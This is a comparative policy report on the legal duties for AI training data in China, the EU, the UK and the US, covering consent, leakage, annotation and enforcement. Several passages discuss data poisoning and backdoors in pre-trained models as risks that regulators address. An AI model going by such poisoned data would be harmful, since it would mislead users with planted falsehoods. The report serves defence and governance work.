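China's binding rules on training data come from three general laws and two more specific sets of rules. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, and an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply these laws to AI services for the public. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, add detail on how companies collect and store data. The Framework and the three standards are voluntary and supplement these rules.

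| Rule | Article | What companies must do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | 27, 29 | Protect data at every stage and report incidents | Leakage |
| Data Security Law | 32 | Collect data by lawful means | Illegal collection |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 13, 27, 29 | Have consent or another legal basis | Illegal collection |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 8 | Keep personal information accurate | False statements about people |
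| Personal Information Protection Law | 51 | Use encryption, access limits and similar measures | Leakage |
| Interim Measures | 7 | Use lawful sources and make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Improper content |
| Interim Measures | 8 | Write clear annotation rules, train annotators and spot-check their work | Faulty annotation |
| Interim Measures | 11 | Keep users' input confidential and collect no unnecessary personal information | Leakage |
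| Network Data Regulations | 9 | Protect stored data from tampering and theft | Poisoning, leakage |
| Network Data Regulations | 19 | Strengthen the security of training data and their processing | All |
| Network Data Regulations | 24 | Delete or anonymise personal information that automatic tools collected without a legal basis | Illegal collection |
| Cybersecurity Law | 23 | Prevent leaks, theft and tampering on networks | Poisoning, leakage |

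Poisoning is the risk these articles cover least well. If an employee slips false documents into a stored dataset, the company may have failed in its duty to prevent tampering. But a stranger who changes a drug dose on a public forum before a crawler copies the page has not tampered with the company's data. The closest duty in that case is in Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which requires companies to take "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data. A company that filtered its data in good faith could argue that it had met this requirement.

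The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public is therefore exempt from them, but the three general laws still apply to it.

Article 21 of the Measures refers officials to the general laws for penalties. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover for a serious violation. The Data Security Law allows fines of up to 2 million yuan if a company neglects its duty to protect data and a large leak results. The amended Cybersecurity Law raised its maximum fine to 10 million yuan for failures with especially serious consequences. Where these laws have no matching rule, officials can warn the company, publicly criticise it or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses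 or the case is serious. None of the three laws deals with annotation, so a company that breached only Article 8 would probably get a warning.

When the government finalised the Measures, Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* noted that it was unclear how developers should apply some requirements during development, or which documents regulators would accept as proof of compliance. GB/T 45654, the standard for generative AI services, resolves the uncertainty about documents by listing the records an assessor should examine.

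### Consent for personal information

In section 4.2.3 of GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China requires companies to obtain people's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent if that information is sensitive. The Network Data Regulations define separate consent as specific and explicit consent to one particular use, so a company cannot obtain it by adding a line to its general terms of service. For example, a company would need separate consent to train on a woman's forum post about her heart medicine, because the post contains health information.

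The English translation of the clause requires companies to obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances laid down by law, which suggests that they always need consent. The appendix for assessors and Article 7 of the Interim Measures use "or" instead, which makes more sense because the Personal Information Protection Law allows some uses without consent.

To check this clause, an assessor takes at least 1,000 items, or 10 per cent, of the data known to contain personal information and looks for consent or another legal basis. The assessor also draws at least 4,000 items at random from all the training data and checks any personal information found there. The assessor repeats both checks for sensitive information. Every item must pass.

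The second check is much stricter than the standard's test for illegal content, which 4 per cent of the sample can fail. If a share s of all items contains personal information without a legal basis, the chance of passing is

(1 − s)⁴⁰⁰⁰.

A company whose data contained one such item in 10,000 would pass 67 per cent of the time, and one whose data contained one in 1,000 would pass only 2 per cent of the time. Ordinary web text names people so often that almost no large crawl could pass unless the law allows companies to use most of this information without consent.

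### Could anyone consent to a web crawl?

Developers cannot realistically ask each person for consent. If only 1 per cent of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix contained personal information, the developer would have to trace the people in about 39 million documents. Many of these people write under pseudonyms or have abandoned their accounts. A post can also describe someone other than its author, so a woman who writes about her own medical history and her husband's could consent only to the use of her own.

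On the developer's behalf, the forum could show its members a separate request to use their health posts for AI training, then license only the posts of those who agreed. This would work for new posts on a site with active members, and the contract would help the developer pass the standard's checks on commercial data. It would help little with old posts, and it would not solve the problem of the husband.

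Developers are more likely to rely on an exception than to seek consent. Under Articles 13 and 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company may use information that a person has made public, within a "reasonable scope", unless the person has clearly refused. The company still needs consent if the use has a major effect on the person's rights. Suppose a woman posts about her heart condition to ask other patients for advice, and a developer trains a chatbot on the post. The developer could argue that she published it for anyone to read. She could reply that she was asking other patients for help, and that a chatbot able to connect her name with her condition goes beyond reasonable use. The law does not mention model training, so either side could win.

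Under GB/T 45654, companies may not collect personal information whose owner has refused permission, or pages that a site has closed to crawlers through robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should not visit. To check compliance, an assessor examines 100 items from the data the company collected itself. If 1 per cent of those data came from forbidden pages, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such item. Robots.txt makes a site owner's refusal easier to recognise, but a patient who posts on the site has no similar file for her own posts.

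The remaining option is to remove the information. Article 24 of the Network Data Regulations covers personal information that automatic collection picks up without consent, and requires companies to delete or anonymise it. If that is technically too difficult, they may only store it and keep it secure. This is probably the most workable rule for web text, because companies have to find and remove private details instead of finding millions of people to get their consent. But a company whose filter misses one name in every 10,000 documents would still have a one in three chance of failing the random check.

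Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, argues that regulation is one of several reasons why China has too little good training data. Lin recommends being lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out, along with an intellectual property exemption and more detailed rules on personal information. The argument for leniency about inputs is strongest for harmless mentions of people, which a model may never repeat, and weaker for medical details, because people who download a model can run it without output filters.

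### Conversations with a chatbot

Consent is easier to obtain from a chatbot's own users, because the company can ask them on screen. GB/T 45654 calls for records of user authorisation whenever a company trains on what people type. Assessors check the records covering at least 1,000 items or 10 per cent of the data.

Users must also have a convenient way to turn off training on their input. The standard's example is a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. Companies must clearly display whether they are collecting input for training and how to stop it.

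A switch that is on by default fits poorly with a requirement for authorisation, since many users will never look for it. The standard does not specify the default. A company might treat acceptance of its terms as authorisation for ordinary conversations, but not for one in which a user describes her heart condition, because accepting the terms would not amount to separate consent.

The test of the switch is also weak. The assessor is supposed to check that turning it off works, but the only expected result is that the displayed status changes to "not collecting". A more useful test would be to type a unique sentence after switching off collection and then search the company's training store for it. The standard also does not require the company to remove conversations it has already used. Under Article 11 of the Interim Measures, users can ask to have their personal information deleted,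 but deleting a log does not remove what a trained model has memorised.

### How filing gives the standard force

GB/T 45654 is voluntary, but it supports a mandatory filing procedure. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators and outside assessors can use the standard as a reference, so a company that wants approval has good reason to run the standard's tests and prepare the records it lists. A company could in theory prove by other means that its service is safe, but it would risk delaying its launch.

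China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications at 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an announcement by the internet regulator CAC (国家网信办). Registration is a local procedure for applications that simply call a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

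These numbers show that companies take the procedure seriously, but not that their training data are clean. The regulator publishes the names of the services that succeed but not the results of their data checks, so outsiders cannot tell how many items an assessor examined or how often a company failed at first. For registered applications, the checks on the underlying model matter most. If those checks missed a problem, every application that uses the model may have it too.

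Regulators can also question a company after launch. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, when inspectors ask, the company must explain the sources and types of its training data and its annotation rules, and provide technical help. Good source records therefore remain useful after a company has completed its filing.

### Campaigns and penalties

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules through campaigns, in which local offices focus on a list of problems for a few months. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* describes one that began in April 2025 and covered violations of privacy and intellectual property rights. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that regulators dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content in the campaign's first phase.

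OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) describes a separate check carried out that spring. A Chinese cybersecurity centre found that 35 mobile apps, including two leading chatbots, had collected personal data beyond what users had authorised or for purposes unrelated to the service. The findings do not show that the companies trained models on the data.

The 2026 campaign was larger and explicitly included data poisoning. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), an official summary, reports that regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first stage and took down nine open-source datasets. This stage also targeted models that had not completed their filing. Officials in Zhejiang province examined the safety of training text, and those in Jiangsu opened a channel for reporting poisoning. DeepSeek added anomaly-detection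 software to its data collection and preparation.

Nine datasets is few compared with 14,000 products, and the summary does not identify them or explain what was wrong with them. The second stage moved further from training data and concentrated on what people make with AI, such as false news, violent content and impersonation. 法治日报's *中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) reports 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalised and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. These totals reflect the fact that regulators can see a fake video on a public site but need a company's cooperation to see its training data.

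Individual penalties show the same pattern. In September 2026 the CAC published ten cases of violations, none of which involved training a model on improper or poisoned data. Four of them are still relevant to developers:

- A data company in Anhui used database software that outsiders could open without authorisation, and failed to delete its test data. Thieves took more than 2,400 internal documents. Officials fined both the company and the manager responsible.
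- A hospital in Henan ran its check-up system with weak passwords that exposed patients' records. After officials ordered repairs, they found 700 security flaws still open, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. They fined the hospital and the manager even though the case was about a risk of leakage, not a theft.
- A property company in Chongqing collected more than 5,000 records of customers' faces without separate consent and received a warning and a fine.
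- A technology company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models without the required security assessment. Officials issued a warning, ordered corrections and took action against the staff responsible.

The regulator said that all of these penalties had already been imposed, but did not give the companies' full names or the size of the fines. The Anhui case resembles the exposure of the DeepSeek database, and the Chongqing case shows that officials enforce the rule on separate consent. The Jiangsu warning suggests that skipping the assessment can bring only a light penalty, at least for a small operator. The only other AI service among the ten, a mini-program in Sichuan, had to go offline because it had not labelled its AI-generated content or carried out an assessment.

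Georgetown's CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter clauses of GB/T 45654, and this record partly supports that doubt. Officials do enforce filing, basic security, and consent for information that a company plainly collected from its customers, but no published case involves a penalty for personal information in scraped training text. Companies may be complying, but lenient assessment is more likely because the relevant clause is so hard to satisfy literally.

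### Legitimate interest in the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on another, "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if it has a good enough reason and people's rights do not outweigh that reason. Chinese law has no direct equivalent to this basis.

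In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, sets out three tests for developers who rely on legitimate interest to use personal data in AI. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. The use of personal data must be necessary, so the developer should consider whether less data or anonymised data would be enough. The developer must also weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, including whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. The Board lists measures that can shift this balance in the developer's favour, such as leaving out sensitive websites, respecting robots.txt and letting people object before training starts.

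The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data, so using the woman's post also requires an exception. One exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public". A post under her own name on an open forum might qualify, but one on a forum for registered patients probably would not. A crawler cannot easily distinguish the two, and the exception does not cover what she wrote about her husband.

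In the Board's view, a finished model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The assessment has to cover all the methods that someone is reasonably likely to use. An extraction test that recovers nothing is therefore not enough if fine-tuning could bring the text back. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine or order the deletion of data and, in some cases, of the model itself. A company that adopts someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the data.

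In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. On a preliminary assessment, the court accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interests, giving weight to the users' right to object and to Meta's removal of some identifying details. The parties could not appeal, but the judgment came in summary proceedings, and a court could rule differently after a full trial. The case also concerned a company that could notify its own users, whereas a developer who scrapes a forum usually has no way to contact the people who write there.

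Supporters of the European approach can argue that developers are able to do what it requires, which is to judge whether a use is justified and what would make it less intrusive. Its weakness is that the developer makes this judgment first, in private, and the woman may never learn of it. A right to object is also much less useful after training. The Chinese consent rule formally gives her more control, but its exception for public information leads to a similar argument about what is reasonable.

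In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. They would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. They would also allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep them out. The first change would mostly write the Board's position into law. The second would matter more because it allows for filters missing some data, as Article 24 of China's Network Data Regulations already does. The Commission's separate amendment to the AI Act postponed several duties but did not change these parts of the GDPR.

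### Data quality and poisoning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers data faults that privacy law mostly does not, but its strictest data rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage the collection, origin and preparation of their data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Unlike the Chinese services standard, the Act sets no percentages.

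Article 15 explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data or on pre-trained components. Developers often build specialised systems on someone else's model, and the rule on pre-trained components gives them a legal reason to guard against backdoors in that model.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hospital device that recommends drug doses may therefore reach patients before its developer has to meet Article 10, though the existing rules on medical devices still apply.

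A general chatbot is not usually high-risk. Its developer has a lighter duty under Article 53 to publish a summary of the training content, including the most heavily scraped web domains. The summary could show that the developer relied on a large site known for falsehoods, but it would probably omit a small patients' forum. A summary by domain also cannot reveal 250 poisoned documents scattered among ordinary pages.

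### The British code of practice

Britain's privacy law closely follows the GDPR. In 2024, the UK's privacy regulator concluded that legitimate interests was the only legal basis realistically available for training generative AI on scraped personal data. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 voluntary principles for dealing with poisoning and other attacks. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow the code.

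The code warns that public training data may be poisoned and that developers will probably discover this only after training, if at all. Developers must therefore record how they obtained public data, where the data came from and how they used them. The record should include at least the address of each scraped page and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that attackers altered a medical site for a week, the developer can check whether it scraped the site that week.

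In a similar check under GB/T 45654, assessors look for timestamps and source information in at least 1,000 items of data that a company collected itself. Neither document requires a hash of each page. The British government presents its records as a tool for investigation, which is realistic.

Other parts of the code match the risks of leakage:

- Developers should consider membership inference when they analyse threats, as well as poisoning.
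- They must protect training data from unauthorised access. Data that are not public may be present only in the environments used for training and development.
- They should test whether users can reconstruct private training data from a model's answers.
- When they revise a model in response to user feedback, they must check and clean the data again.

The last point would help against campaigns of dishonest votes. The code covers annotation in much less detail. It recommends documenting the human feedback used in training, but does not set rules for training annotators or reviewing their work.

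The British government planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in 2025, followed by a European Standard, EN 304 223. Buyers in any country can cite the standard in a contract. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### The United States

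The United States has no general federal privacy law and no federal rule on the quality of training data. Specific laws protect some information, such as the health privacy law HIPAA, which applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors but not to a forum where patients talk to one another. California's privacy law is broader, but it largely excludes information that people have made public. The woman's post would therefore have less protection in California than in China or the EU.

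The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company deceives its customers or treats them unfairly. It alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement, finalised in May 2021, required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. Deleting the models deals with memorisation more thoroughly than deleting only the dataset. But the FTC could use this remedy because Everalbum had made promises to its users, whereas a developer who scrapes a forum has made none to the forum's members.

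States have started to require AI developers to disclose more about their training data. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. The description might show that a dataset includes personal information without identifying whose it is. American companies have only voluntary guidance on data poisoning, chiefly the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the data-security guidance that the NSA published with allied agencies in May 2025.

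### The duties compared

In the table, "high-risk duties" means the postponed parts of the AI Act. Criminal laws against child abuse images apply everywhere, in addition to the duties listed.

| Risk | Place | Binding duty | Voluntary guidance | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper content | China | Lawful sources; measures to improve accuracy | GB/T 45654: 5% limit for each source | Filing; samples of at least 4,000 items |
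| | EU | High-risk duties: relevant, representative data with few errors | No numerical limit | Published summaries for general models; assessment of high-risk systems |
| | UK | Accuracy of personal data | Little on content in the code of practice | Investigation by the privacy regulator |
| | US | No general duty | NIST framework | Published descriptions in California; lawsuits |
| Poisoning | China | Protect stored data from tampering | GB/T 45652: search for poisoned data | Company's plans and records |
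| | EU | High-risk duties: prevent, detect and respond to attacks | EN 304 223 | Assessment, often by the developer |
| | UK | Security of personal data | Code of practice: record page address and time | Developer's records after a reported attack |
| | US | No general duty | NSA guidance | Checks by developers and buyers |
| Faulty annotation | China | Clear rules, training and spot checks | GB/T 45674 | Task logs and review records |
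| | EU | High-risk duties: manage annotation and labelling | No official rules as detailed as China's | Technical documents for high-risk systems |
| | UK | No specific duty | Code of practice: document human feedback | Developer's records |
| | US | No specific duty | NIST framework, in general terms | Checks by developers and buyers |
| Leakage and misuse of personal data | China | Consent or another legal basis; security measures | GB/T 45654: opt-out within four clicks | Samples for consent; inspections and fines |
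| | EU | Legal basis, security and a right to object | Opinion 28/2024 | Privacy regulators and courts |
| | UK | Similar to the EU | Code of practice: protect data and test outputs | Privacy regulator and courts |
| | US | No deception or unfair treatment; laws for some sectors and states | NSA guidance | FTC, state officials and lawsuits |
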